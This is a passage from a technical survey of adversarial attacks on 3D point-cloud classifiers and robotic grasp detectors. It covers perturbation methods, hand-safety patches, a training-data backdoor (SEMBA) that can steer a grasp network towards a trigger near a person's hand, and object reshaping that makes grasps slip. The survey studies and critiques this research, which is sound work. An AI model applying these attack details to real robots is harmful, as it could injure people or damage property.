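Much of the later work tries to hide the shifts, usually by keeping points on the surface. In *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) estimate the surface normal at each point from its neighbours, rotate the coordinates so that one axis lies along the normal, and discard the gradient along that axis, so the point can move only within the tangent plane. They use the length of the remaining gradient, √(g₁² + g₂²), as the point's sensitivity. Perturbing only the most sensitive 30% of points lowered accuracy by more than 40% on several classifiers.

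Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, let points leave the surface but pull them back. They train a denoising network to give, for any position q, a direction F(q) towards the surface. At each step they change the direction d in which the attack would move a point from p to p′:

d ← d + θ‖p′ − p‖ · F(p′)/‖F(p′)‖, with θ = 0.5.

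The pull grows with the distance the point has travelled. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, the pull cut the average L2 distance from 0.719 to 0.366, and every attack still succeeded. Reversing the pull raised the distance to 0.821. But the benefit depends on the dataset. On ShapeNet Part, the guided attack's average distance against PointNet was 0.780, barely lower than the 0.785 of an ordinary iterative gradient attack.

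These methods suit an attacker who edits the point cloud directly. Changing a depth image can move points only along the camera's viewing rays, which are roughly perpendicular to a surface that faces the camera. On such a surface, an attacker who can change only depth values can make almost none of the shifts along the tangent plane that Huang and colleagues recommend, and must instead move points off the surface, which both papers try to avoid.

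Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, change the size of each point's step but not its direction. Many attacks move every point equally far, including points that hardly affect the output. Chen and colleagues instead multiply each point's step by the length of its gradient divided by the longest gradient in the cloud, so a point with gradient 0.2 in a cloud whose maximum is 0.8 takes a quarter of a full step. They also try the smallest step size first and search for a larger one only if it fails. Their attack and the tangent-plane attack both always succeeded against PointNet++, but the average L2 distance was 0.164 for theirs and 1.165 for the tangent-plane attack.

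Their second method, SubAttack, splits the cloud into at most four subsets, keeps those that the classifier still recognises on their own, attacks every combination of them, and returns the successful result with the smallest distance. A hash of the coordinates assigns points to subsets, so each subset is scattered over the whole object, although the paper presents the method as a way to focus on critical regions. L2 fell only from 0.164 to 0.156, while the time per cloud rose from about 9 to 68 seconds.

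### Adding points

An attacker can put a new point anywhere in space, and gradient descent from a random position often gets stuck near where it started. Xiang and colleagues begin with copies of the object's critical points, the ones that supply PointNet's maxima. They optimise the copies' positions with the same objective as before, using the Hausdorff or Chamfer distance for D. Copies that end up within 0.01 of the surface don't count as added. All trials succeeded, adding an average of 88 points under the Hausdorff penalty and 51 under the Chamfer penalty.

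Scattered points in mid-air look like noise, so another version of the attack adds compact clusters. The attacker takes eight objects of the target class, collects the 32 most important critical points of each, and runs a clustering algorithm on all 256. The largest clusters show where objects of that class have features that PointNet relies on. The attacker puts 32 points in each of the one, two or three largest clusters, then optimises their positions with an added penalty on each cluster's diameter.

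| Added shapes | Success, free clusters | Average cluster diameter | Success, miniature aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 0.54 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.31 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 97.3% |

The last column is for clusters that start as small aeroplanes, with a penalty for changing shape. On the mug, a single free cluster would be about 32 mm across, whereas three would be about 11 mm each. Success rates differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For the hardest pair of object and wrong class, a single cluster succeeded in only 4% of trials.

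Zhang and colleagues started their attached points at random and got much weaker results. With 32 points, accuracy fell only from 89.20% to 83.89%. Accuracy was still 75.12% with 100 points and a budget that let the points drift far from the object. Their attack only had to cause some error, which is easier than forcing a chosen class, so the other attack's better starting positions probably explain much of the gap. The papers also differ in their test objects and distance penalty settings.

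### Removing points

Deleting a point has no gradient, because a point is either there or not. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) approximate deletion by moving the point towards the centre of the object, where they expect it to carry little information. They checked this by deleting 100 points from one copy of a cloud and moving the same points to the centre in another. PointNet gave both copies the same label in more than 95% of cases.

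If rᵢ is a point's distance from the centre and L is the classification loss, which here the attacker wants to raise, the point's saliency is

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ².

A point at r = 1 with a derivative of −0.5 scores 0.5, while one at r = 0.5 with a derivative of −1 scores only 0.25, so the formula gives more weight to points at the extremities. The attacker deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats. Recomputing matters because a point may become important only after its neighbour is deleted.

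Deleting 200 of 1,024 points chosen by saliency reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% after 200 random deletions. The best strategy based on critical points alone reduced it to 58.1%. The deleted points tended to form clusters, and deleting points with negative saliency improved accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, lists Drop100 and Drop200, which delete 100 and 200 points, as popular standard attacks.

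The detachment method of Zhang and colleagues, which ranks points by how much deleting each one would lower PointNet's maxima, was weaker. Accuracy fell to 83.89% after 20 deletions, 69.32% after 100 and 67.58% after 200. In their random control, PointNet stayed robust up to about 200 deletions, so the choice of points mattered. But the second hundred deletions lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. This may be because the method ranks each point separately. If two neighbours supply nearly the same maximum, deleting either one barely lowers it, so both rank low.

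### Moving only a few points

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, look for small groups of points that work better together. They rank points by gradient and keep the top 256 as candidates. For any group of candidates, the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to their coordinates. The attack adds a candidate only if the enlarged Hessian stays positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If A is the Hessian of the current group, C the block for the new point and B the interaction between them, the test is that

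C − BᵀA⁻¹B

has only positive eigenvalues, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The attack then shifts the chosen points using the objective of Xiang and colleagues.

The paper claims more than its mathematics supports. For a convex loss, the loss of a weighted mixture of shifts lies below the weighted average of their losses, which helps an attacker who is minimising the loss. The paper prints this inequality the other way round. More seriously, the test doesn't require the points to interact. If B is zero, the points have no joint effect to second order, but the new point still passes whenever C is positive definite.

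The attack always succeeded against PointNet, DGCNN, a point-cloud transformer and the more recent Mamba3D, moving between 32 and 62 of 1,024 points. This held on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans. An earlier sparse attack moved 36 points on PointNet and succeeded 89.38% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Tang and colleagues ran the older sparse attacks with their published settings but configured their own for maximum success.

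Shifting just two points fooled PointNet in 87.8% of ModelNet40 cases, but when fewer points are shifted, each has to move farther. The L2 distance for two points was 0.449, so if they moved equally, each moved about 19 mm on the mug. The same calculation gives about 5 mm for 34 points, compared with 0.6 mm when Xiang and colleagues moved every point. A sparse attack is therefore easier than a dense one only if the attacker finds it harder to move many points than to move a few points farther.

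Published distances also vary between papers. For projected gradient descent against PointNet on ModelNet40, *Less Is More* reports a Chamfer distance of 26.6 × 10⁻⁴, while the 2024 paper on surface-guided shifts, from an overlapping research group, reports 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. Both report 100% success. Ranking attacks by numbers from separate papers is therefore unreliable.

### Black-box attacks

Early attacks computed on a substitute network transferred poorly to other networks. The point shifts that Xiang and colleagues computed for PointNet fooled PointNet++ in 3.9% of cases, DGCNN in 1.9%, and a second PointNet with different starting weights in only 5.5%. Adding three clusters of points fooled the second PointNet in 48.3% of cases, but PointNet++ in only 8.9%.

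Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness and then a simple remedy called momentum, which means adding each new normalised gradient to the sum of the earlier ones and following the total. With ordinary gradients computed on PointNet, the accuracy of PointNet++ on the transferred clouds was 94.21%, almost unchanged. With momentum it fell from 80.30% to 5.46%. (The accuracies before the attack differ because each test used only objects that the attack had succeeded on.) This improvement does not seem to hold generally, since Chen and colleagues still described progress on transfer as limited in 2025.

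An attacker can instead query the target. Huang and colleagues rank the points by sensitivity on a substitute network, then move the most sensitive point a small step along its best direction and query the target for its scores. They also try the opposite step, keep a change if the true class's score falls, and go on to the next point. The ranking carries over because different classifiers are largely sensitive to the same points. On average, the most sensitive 30% of points for two networks overlapped by 75.8%, compared with 30% by chance. The attack needs at most two queries per point, or about 2,000 for a classifier's input cloud.

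### What has to change for a grasp detector

Scene-sized clouds change both the attacker's budget and the number of points that matter. At 20 points per square centimetre, a mug with 50 cm² of visible surface has about 1,000 points, close to the 1,024 in a classifier's input. But if random sampling keeps one point in five, an attacker who moves 34 points can expect only about seven of them to remain.

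Averages over the scene are also misleading. If 50 points move 10 mm off the surface, the Chamfer distance is about 0.5 mm in a cloud of 1,024 points but 0.025 mm in one of 20,000. A sensible adaptation would limit the attack to one object and its surroundings, cap each point's shift, and report how many points moved.

Zheng and colleagues approximate deleting a point by moving it to the object's centre, which is usually uninformative. This doesn't carry over directly to a tabletop scene, whose median may lie on the table or inside another object, where a new point could block a grasp. The attacker could instead move points towards the centre of their own neighbourhood, or delete a patch and run the detector again. Adding points also works differently if the attacker edits a depth image, because a new point must replace the reading at its pixel or fill a dropout.

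A grasp detector returns many valid grasps, so the attacker has to replace the class-score term in Xiang and colleagues' objective with a loss on the ranked list of grasps. Their search for λ also requires checking whether the attack succeeded. This only involves checking the predicted label for a classifier, but for a detector the attacker has to run non-maximum suppression and the collision filter, find the grasp that the robot would execute, and check against an object model that this grasp fails.

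Random subsampling is the change that, on current evidence, seems most likely to hinder an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues averaged PointNet's gradient over 100 random samples of 500 points at each step, accuracy stayed at 87.78%, compared with 9.25% under the ordinary attack at the same budget. They suspected that the gradients varied too much between samples. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) reports a similar test that dropped 524 of 1,024 points at random in each of 100 iterations. This helped the attack somewhat against a defended PointNet but not against other architectures. A detector keeps a smaller share of its points than either test did, but 20,000 points still cover a surface far more densely than 500, so the gradients may vary less, though results on classifiers can't settle this.

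Averaging also takes a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues' sparse attack uses ten searches of 500 steps, or 5,000 gradients. Averaging over 100 draws per step would raise that to 500,000, and at 0.1 seconds per gradient the attack would take about 14 hours for one scene. In a query attack, the detector's scores change between draws even when the cloud doesn't, so a small improvement may be due to chance.

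Classifiers centre each object and scale it to a unit ball, so a shift of 0.05 means 1.5 mm on a cup with a radius of 30 mm and 10 mm on a box with a bounding radius of 200 mm. A grasp detector works in real units because its gripper has a fixed opening, so the perturbation budget has to be in millimetres. Normalisation also hides attacks that would be effective on a robot. If every point of a mug moves 10 mm towards an overhead camera, centring removes the shift and a classifier receives almost the same cloud, but a grasp detector would place the gripper about 10 mm too high above the table.

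## Attacks tested on grasping systems

Experiments on classifiers cannot show what happens when a robot acts on altered data, but three research groups have tested attacks on grasping itself. Naif Alharthi and Martim Brandão of King's College London lowered a network's grasp scores. A group at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology used image patches to steer 4-DoF networks. In *AdvGrasp* (2025), Wang, Han and colleagues reshaped objects so that chosen grasps would slip.

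None of these studies altered the input to a 6-DoF detector, such as GraspNet (the GraspNet-1Billion baseline), Contact-GraspNet, GPD or AnyGrasp, and then measured the grasps it returned. AdvGrasp comes closest, because some of the grasps it attacks came from GraspNet, but it doesn't rerun GraspNet on the reshaped objects.

### One pixel and one small sphere

A grasp quality network takes an image and a candidate grasp, proposed by another part of the system, and returns a quality score. In *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (2024), Alharthi and Brandão adapted attacks on image classifiers to these networks. Wang and colleagues describe a digital version, which changes the intensity of a single pixel, and a physical version, which places a barely visible sphere in the scene. Both are meant to reduce the predicted quality of a grasp. The *Code & data* page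 of the RRAI Lab at King's College London offers code for generating such attacks.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a 6-DoF detector. Changing one pixel of a depth image moves only one point, which random sampling would usually discard, although a collision filter might still react to it. A sphere is more likely to be sampled. At 20 points per square centimetre, a sphere 5 mm across covers about four points, and a detector that keeps one point in five would keep at least one of them about 59% of the time. This assumes the camera can resolve the sphere, which depends on the sphere's size and position and the sensor's noise.

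Wang and colleagues raise two objections to attacks of this kind. The first is that some robots don't use a neural network to judge grasps, which matters little for the detectors discussed here because they all rank grasps by a predicted score. The second, more serious objection is that a lower score does not mean the robot will drop anything. A digital attack doesn't change the object, so a grasp that would have held before the attack would still hold. The attack does harm only if the robot switches to a worse grasp or finds none that it will accept.

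### Patches that steer a robot away from hands

The Japanese group uses adversarial attacks to make its own robot safer. A network that can grasp unfamiliar objects may also give high scores to a person's hand, or to an object right beside it. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025) addresses this with a method called QFAAP, which overlays an optimised colour pattern, or patch, on the hand in the camera image. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to depth under the name MAQP.

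MAQP targets five 4-DoF networks: GG-CNN, GG-CNN2, GR-ConvNet, FCG-Net and SE-ResUNet. Each predicts a map of grasp quality over the image, so a patch on the image has a matching region in the output. The attack is white-box because it needs the network's gradients. All five networks take colour and depth together as input, some only after the researchers added input channels, so the results don't isolate the effect of depth alone.

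The method has two stages. Before deployment, Xie and colleagues paste a colour patch and a depth patch at the same random position in each training image and adjust both to minimise

L = −mean(Q) + 0.1 Var(Q) + 0.5 |min Q − max Q̃| + 0.1 T.

Q stands for the scores inside the patch, Q̃ for the scores outside it, and T for a penalty meant to keep the pattern smooth. The mean and variance terms favour scores that are high and even across the patch. The third term favours equality between the worst score inside and the best score outside, although the paper describes it as encouraging scores inside the patch to exceed those outside. If the worst inside score is 0.9 and the best outside score is 0.6, the term adds 0.15 to the loss. It adds nothing if both are 0.6, and only the mean term rewards raising the scores inside the patch beyond that point.

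The second stage runs on the robot. A separate network finds the hand in each frame, and the software replaces the hand's colour and depth values with the patch. One gradient step then adapts the patch to the hand's outline by raising the mean score inside it. Finally, the software sets every score in the hand region to zero and picks the best remaining grasp.

The patch raises the hand's score, which is meant to lower the scores of the hand's neighbours by giving them a strong competitor. The hand's score is then set to zero, which is enough on its own to stop the robot from choosing the hand.

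Xie and colleagues measure the patch's performance with Q-ACC, a percentage where higher is better. On the Cornell dataset, which has 885 images of single objects, Q-ACC ranged from 70.1% for GG-CNN to 97.2% for SE-ResUNet. On OCID, which has about 1,700 images of clutter, it ranged from 85.7% to 97.6%. These scores come from images and involve no physical grasps.

### The depth limit in MAQP

MAQP is relevant to depth attacks mainly because it gives depth a perturbation budget of its own. In the second stage, a colour value may change by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit for a depth value d is

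ε′(d) = ε(1 + λ(d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min)),

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest depths in the image. The limit grows linearly from ε at the nearest pixel to (1 + λ)ε at the farthest. The paper describes λ as a hyperparameter but gives no value for it. If λ were 1 and the scale from 0 to 1 covered 500 mm of depth, the limit would be about 16 mm at the nearest pixel and 31 mm at the farthest.

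The growing limit only loosely models the depth-sensor noise that Xie and colleagues say it reflects. A stereo camera's depth error grows roughly with the square of the distance, but the limit also depends on the nearest and farthest surfaces in view. With λ = 1 and the nearest surface at 500 mm, a surface at 600 mm gets 1.5ε if the farthest surface is at 700 mm, but only 1.2ε if the farthest is at 1,000 mm. The sensor's noise at 600 mm is the same in both scenes. The formula also doesn't limit the total change, because it applies only after the software has replaced the hand's depth values with the patch.

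The researchers tested each part of MAQP by removing it. These are the Q-ACC values without and with the part:

| Network | Separate starting patterns for colour and depth | Rebalanced gradients | Depth limit that grows with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG-CNN2 | 96.3 → 94.9 | 90.6 → 93.1 | 87.5 → 90.3 |
| GR-ConvNet | 93.4 → 94.4 | 91.5 → 93.0 | 88.2 → 89.5 |
| FCG-Net | 89.6 → 92.4 | 88.4 → 85.3 | 89.2 → 85.9 |

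Increasing the depth limit seems to help two networks and hurt the third, labelled FCG-Net. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to FCG-Net's origin as a colour-only network, but two of the labels may be swapped. In the main Cornell results, GR-ConvNet has a Q-ACC of 85.9% and a runtime of 0.016 seconds, while FCG-Net has 89.5% and 0.047 seconds. The results of the depth-limit test give each network the other's figures. If the main results are right, the network that got worse was GR-ConvNet, which was designed for colour and depth, so a colour-only origin cannot explain the loss.

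The limit also probably didn't affect the patches. The software takes only one gradient step per frame, with a learning rate of 0.008. In the usual form of this method, each value moves by the learning rate in the direction of the gradient's sign. A single step of 0.008 can't reach a limit of 0.031, so the fixed and growing limits would give identical patches. However, the equation Xie and colleagues print for QFAAP puts the learning rate inside the sign function. Under that equation, each value would move by a full unit before the limit cut it back, so the limit would determine the size of the step.

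Rebalancing the gradients raises a similar problem, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign. If MAQP kept QFAAP's sign step, the two- or three-point differences in that column must have some other cause. The Cornell test set has only about 90 images, and the tables give a single value per setting. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that a budget shaped like sensor noise improves a depth attack.

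### MAQP on a robot

For the physical trials, Xie and colleagues mounted a RealSense D435 on a robot arm and arranged ten unfamiliar objects into five scenes. A person moved a hand to within 5 mm of the highest-scoring object, withdrew the hand, and brought it back. A trial succeeded if the robot turned away from the object, returned to it, and turned away again. The patch from the first stage succeeded in 21 of 25 trials, and the version adapted to the hand's outline succeeded in 23 of 25.

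A difference of two trials is too small to show that the adaptation helps. With 25 trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 65–94% and 75–98%. The trials also had no condition without a patch, so they don't show how often the robot would have turned away anyway. The most useful control would have zeroed the hand's scores without using the patch. For the colour-only method, *Safe AI-Powered Visual Grasping for Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, 2026) does show grasping with and without QFAAP while two hands interfere.

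MAQP is also limited as evidence about hostile attacks because the researchers control the software. They can read each frame, locate the hand and rewrite the pixels before they reach the network. An intruder with that much access could usually send the arm a false grasp pose instead. The digital overlay also avoids the hardest part of a physical depth attack. A colour patch can be printed on a glove, but a depth patch would need a surface with the right relief, which the camera would have to measure accurately.

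A 6-DoF detector would probably respond differently to the same overlay. The depth patch would become points in the cloud, and the detector might sample some of them, use a few as seeds and discard others as ungraspable. MAQP's loss doesn't account for any of these steps, so its Q-ACC values can't predict how the detector would respond.

### Depth triggers planted during training

Li's thesis also describes a backdoor attack in which depth matters more. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the network behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. This requires access to the training data, whereas an adversarial perturbation works on an already trained network.

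The SEMBA attack builds a square trigger from the pixel value that deviates most from the rest of the dataset. The trigger is a black square at maximum depth for Cornell and a blue square at minimum depth for OCID. The poisoned network learns to give the square the highest grasp quality score. If an object that resembles the trigger lies near a person's hand, the robot may reach for it and hit the hand.

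Li attacked 4-DoF networks, including GR-ConvNet, FCG-Net and GG-CNN, and ran experiments on a robot with a RealSense D435. The thesis shows successful attacks in dense clutter with a depth-only trigger, and both successes and failures with a colour-only trigger. So a depth pattern alone can control a grasp network's ranking if the attacker has trained the network to respond to it. These results don't establish that a pattern of similar size would work on an untampered network.

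### Reshaping an object so that a grasp slips

AdvGrasp attacks the mechanics of the grasp rather than the network. The attacker starts with a 3D model of an object and a grasp that is known to work, then deforms the object until that grasp becomes weaker. This requires no network parameters or gradients, but the attacker must know in advance where the fingers will close. Wang and colleagues attack two properties of the grasp, which they call lift capability and grasp stability.

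Lift capability is the object's weight divided by the smallest squeezing force that can hold it. Suppose two fingers press horizontally on opposite sides of a 1 kg object, which weighs 9.8 N. The simulations use a friction coefficient of 0.6, so each finger can support 0.6 N of weight for every newton it presses with. Each finger therefore has to press with at least 9.8/(2 × 0.6), or about 8.2 N. The simulated strawberry came very close to this minimum, at 8.3 N.

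Most objects need more grip force because their centre of mass doesn't lie on the line between the fingers. If it is 20 mm to one side, gravity twists the object with a torque of about 0.2 N·m, and the fingers must press harder to stop it from rotating. AdvGrasp reduces lift capability by changing the object's shape to increase this torque.

Grasp stability is a grasp's resistance to outside pushes and twists. A push or twist can be written as a wrench, which is six numbers, three for force and three for torque. For a given squeeze, the wrenches the fingers can produce fill a region of six-dimensional space. Stability is the distance from the origin to the nearest boundary of that region, so it measures the grasp in its weakest direction. If a grasp could resist 12 N from the left, 9 N from the right and 4 N from above, and these were the only directions, its stability would be 4.

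AdvGrasp lowers grasp stability by tilting the surface under the fingers. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a finger's force can lean up to 31 degrees from the surface normal before the finger slips. If the deformation tilts the normal by 10 degrees, the force can lean only 21 degrees from the pressing direction on one side, and 41 degrees on the other. A weaker push can then dislodge the object if resisting it requires the force to lean toward the 21-degree side.

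The full attack minimises

LC + 10,000 GS + 50 Lap,

where LC is lift capability, GS is grasp stability, and Lap is a penalty for rough surfaces. The penalty compares each vertex of the new model with its neighbours, so it measures how smooth the object is and not how far it has moved from the original shape. Wang and colleagues report that the deformations are small, but the objective contains no fixed perturbation budget.

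The algorithm surrounds the object with a box, spreads control points over the box's faces, and moves the points at random to bend the object inside. It uses simulated annealing, which accepts some moves that worsen the result early in the search, to avoid getting stuck, and fewer of them later. After each of five rounds, it halves the spacing between control points. At the published settings, one round has about 900 cooling steps.

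### Results on 20 simulated objects

Wang and colleagues took 20 objects from GraspNet-1Billion, including a cracker box, a banana and a computer mouse. For each object they generated five two-finger grasps with GraspNet, five more with the analytic method of the earlier grasp planner Dex-Net 2.0, and five three-finger grasps with the GenDexGrasp network. They kept only the grasps that lifted the original object in simulation. A grasp counted as failed if the object slipped by more than 20 mm or turned by more than 10 degrees.

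The paper gives results for each object. Averaged over all 20, they are:

| Measure | Two fingers, original | Two fingers, attacked | Three fingers, original | Three fingers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest force that lifts 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Largest mass lifted at 50 N per finger | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Largest outside force resisted | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

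The attack weakens grasps on average but is unreliable for individual objects. In 6 of the 20 two-finger cases, the full attack reduced the force needed to lift the object instead of increasing it. For the toy aeroplane, the force fell from 29.2 N to 14.6 N. An attack on lift capability alone reduced the force for only two objects and raised the average to 27.3 N. The full attack may have done worse on lifting because it gives a large weight to stability.

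The measures are also inconsistent. An object that needs less force to lift 1 kg should allow a heavier load at 50 N, but the largest mass that the gripper could lift with the altered aeroplane fell from 3.6 kg to 1.8 kg. The results for the shampoo and the racquetball are inconsistent in the same way. The simulated outcome therefore depends on more than simple friction, and a single number for one object is not very reliable.

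Even the successful attacks mostly removed a safety margin. At 50 N per finger, the two-finger gripper could still lift every altered object, even if it weighed 1.8 kg. The attack therefore makes a robot drop a 1 kg object only if the robot grips gently or something knocks the object. Resistance to knocks fell most for the banana, from 56 N to 19 N, but the altered mouse was the easiest to dislodge, with its resistance falling from 25 N to 1 N.

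The results also combine GraspNet's two-finger grasps with those of Dex-Net 2.0, so they don't show whether grasps from a 6-DoF detector are easier or harder to defeat than grasps from an analytic planner.

### Two printed objects

To test the attack on a robot, Wang and colleagues 3D-printed a soup can and a bottle of Dabao SOD lotion, each in its original and altered shape. They hollowed out the prints and put lead balls inside so that each weighed 1 kg. The gripper lifted both original objects and dropped both altered ones, with its force limited to 30 N for the bottles and 20 N for the cans.

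Both results agree with the simulation, in which the bottle needed 27.9 N before the attack and 32.8 N after it, and the can needed 16.2 N before and 32.0 N after. The chosen limits of 30 N for the bottle and 20 N for the can fall between these values, so the attack should make a difference at those limits. By the same figures, a gripper that pressed with 35 N should have lifted all four objects.

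The added lead also matters because, if the force needed is proportional to weight, an altered can weighing 350 g would need only about 11 N. The lead supplies much of the weight, so the position of the lead balls affects the torque on the gripper. If they settled differently in the two versions of an object, part of the effect would come from the lead rather than the shape.

The experiment shows that changing an object's shape can make a working grasp fail on real hardware. But it tested only one chosen grasp per object, and the robot did not scan the altered object and choose again. If a detector had scanned the altered can, it might have proposed a different grasp that held.

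### Whether a changed score means a failed grasp

On ordinary objects, a high score can be a good guide to whether a grasp will work. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) reports that its planner, an older 4-DoF system, classified 69 grasps as robust on 40 unfamiliar household objects, and only one was a false positive. This result doesn't show how many of the grasps the planner rejected would have worked.

Wang and colleagues used PointNetGPD, which classified each grasp as good or bad from nearby points, to test whether high-scoring grasps on their altered objects would hold. They compared its classifications with a physics simulation, in which a grasp was bad if it ended up more than 30 mm or 10 degrees from where it should have been. The simulation classified most of the attacked grasps as bad, but PointNetGPD did not identify them as bad, so a high score did not mean that the grasp would hold.

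Part of the reason is that PointNetGPD receives only the points near the gripper, so a bulge at the far end of a bottle can shift the centre of mass without changing the network's input. A depth camera couldn't detect the lead inside the printed objects either. Tilted surfaces under the fingers do appear in the nearby points, and a better network might detect them. Wang and colleagues don't separate failures caused by missing information from those caused by scoring the nearby points badly, so their comparison can't show how much a better local score would help.

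The attack was also not designed to fool PointNetGPD. The disagreement between the score and the physics was a side effect of weakening the grasps. Adding a term to keep the predicted score high would probably produce more such cases, though nobody in these studies tried it.

Older work at Berkeley, described in IEEE Spectrum, provides evidence of the same gap between predicted and actual grasp success. Researchers perturbed shapes until they had no directly opposing surfaces, and used a deep learning algorithm to design more complex objects. A planning policy from the Dex-Net project predicted that every computed grasp would succeed, but some failed in preliminary tests with a real gripper.

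Detectors also give some good grasps low scores, even without an attack. Wang and colleagues show a GraspNet-1Billion scene in which one of GraspNet's high-scoring grasps fails and a low-scoring one succeeds. This is one example, but Yuan and colleagues also found many sound grasps low in detectors' lists. If an attack pushes a good grasp down the list, another good one may therefore take its place.

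A changed score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a failed grasp. AdvGrasp can make a grasp fail while PointNetGPD still classifies it as good, and a one-pixel attack can lower a score while the grasp remains as good as before. Scores are still worth recording because they determine which grasp the robot tries, but they are not a substitute for measuring whether the grasp succeeds.

### What an experiment would have to measure

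A physical attack can change both the object and the grasp that the detector chooses. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs the success rate for four combinations:

| | Executed on the original object | Executed on the altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp chosen from the original scan | Normal performance | Effect of the new shape on an old grasp |
| Grasp chosen from the altered scan | Effect of misleading data alone | Full effect of a physical attack |

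Wang and colleagues measured the top row. A digital attack belongs in the lower-left cell because it changes the data but not the object. The MAQP robot trials are of this type, but they used 4-DoF networks, had no condition without the patch, and recorded whether the robot turned away rather than whether it held an object. None of these studies reports either value in the bottom row for a 6-DoF detector.

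The missing values could change the conclusion. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of normal trials, and the same grasps succeed in 40% of trials on the altered object. If the robot scans the altered object and succeeds in 85% of trials with newly chosen grasps, the loss is 10 percentage points rather than the 55 measured with the original grasps. A result below 40% would instead suggest that the altered scan had caused the detector to choose even worse grasps.

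To explain why an attack succeeded or failed, experimenters need more than the success rate. For each trial, they should also save the full list of grasps before and after the collision filter, and test the top 50 against the object's true shape. This would show whether good grasps disappeared from the list, fell in the ranking, or were still available when the robot chose a bad one. They should separately count trials in which the detector returns no acceptable grasp, because a robot that stops poses a different risk from one that drops a heavy object.

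A fair test also needs a control with random changes of the same size, to show whether the attacker's choice of points matters. If the detector samples its input at random, it should process each altered cloud many times, because one lucky draw could make an attack look stronger than it is. Twenty-five trials per condition are too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 70%, at the 5% significance level, would require about 62 trials per condition.

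## Object shapes and clutter that could produce the perturbation

An attacker without access to the robot's data has to reshape an object, attach something to it or add clutter. Algorithms that shift, add and remove points mostly do not enforce this limit, and many of the clouds they produce could not come from any real scene. Checking a cloud against the geometry of a single depth view shows whether a real scene could produce it.

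### What one depth view can contain

A depth image holds only the first opaque surface on each pixel's ray, so a 640 by 480 image never gives more than 307,200 points, whatever the attacker puts in the scene. (At the edges of objects, a real camera may mix two surfaces in one reading.)

If D is the original depth image and N(u, v) is the depth at which a ray meets a newly added object, the altered image is

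D′(u, v) = min(D(u, v), N(u, v)).

Adding an object lowers the depth readings of rays that hit it and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't push any point away from the camera. To do that, the attacker has to carve a dent, or move or remove something. A partial workaround is to cover a surface with a 3 mm layer that is thinner in places. This creates dents relative to the rest of the surface, but brings most of it 3 mm closer to the camera.

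| Edit to the point cloud | What a real change to the scene does |
|---|---|
| Move a visible point along its ray | The same, if a bump or dent puts the surface there |
| Slide a point along the surface | Nothing comparable, because the rays stay fixed and only the depths change |
| Add a point in front of a surface and keep the one behind | The new surface replaces the point behind |
| Delete a point and leave a gap | The ray continues to the next surface and records a point there |
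| Move a point on a hidden surface | Nothing, because the camera never recorded that point |

The floating clusters of Xiang and colleagues break the third rule because they add points without removing any. A real cluster would need a solid object and something to hold it up, and the object would hide part of the surface behind it. The last rule affects every classifier attack that samples points from a complete computer model, since roughly half of those points lie on the side facing away from the camera. A real gap in the data requires a dropout, which depends on materials and light rather than shape.

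A physical change to an object appears in every view that includes it. A 10 mm bump on top of a box lowers an overhead camera's depth readings by 10 mm and raises the box's outline in a side camera's view by the same amount. A digital attacker can raise a surface in one image and lower it in the next, but merging the views may then cancel the changes. A real bump avoids this problem, but the attacker must find one shape that works from every viewpoint the robot might use. Objects also land in different orientations. If a box is equally likely to come to rest on any of its six faces, a camera directly overhead sees a bump on a given face only one time in six.

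### Relief, protrusions and clutter

Shallow relief, such as a bump, ridge or dent, mainly shifts points. On a surface facing the camera at distance Z, points from neighbouring pixels are Z/f apart, where f is the focal length in pixels. At 0.6 m with f = 600, this spacing is 1 mm, so a bump 10 mm square and 3 mm high moves about 100 points 3 mm towards the camera. A detector that draws 20,000 points from the full image would keep six or seven of them, or about 20 if the robot first crops the cloud to 100,000 points.

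Relief has a larger effect on surfaces the camera sees at a slant. If the surface normal makes an angle θ with the ray, relief of height h changes the reading by h/cos θ. At 60 degrees, the same 3 mm bump moves its points by 6 mm, although it covers only about 50 pixels. An overhead camera often sees the sides of an object, where the fingers usually make contact, at such angles.

A thin protrusion or a small separate object adds points and removes the ones behind it. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels points straight down from 600 mm above a table, and a post 30 mm tall and 3 mm wide stands where the viewing ray is 30 degrees off the vertical. The post hides a strip of table behind it about 17 mm long (30 × tan 30°). About 50 readings move from the table to the post, up to 30 mm higher. At that angle, the post appears about 346 pixels from the image centre, near a corner.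 Directly below the camera, the same post would hide only the table under it and occupy about ten pixels.

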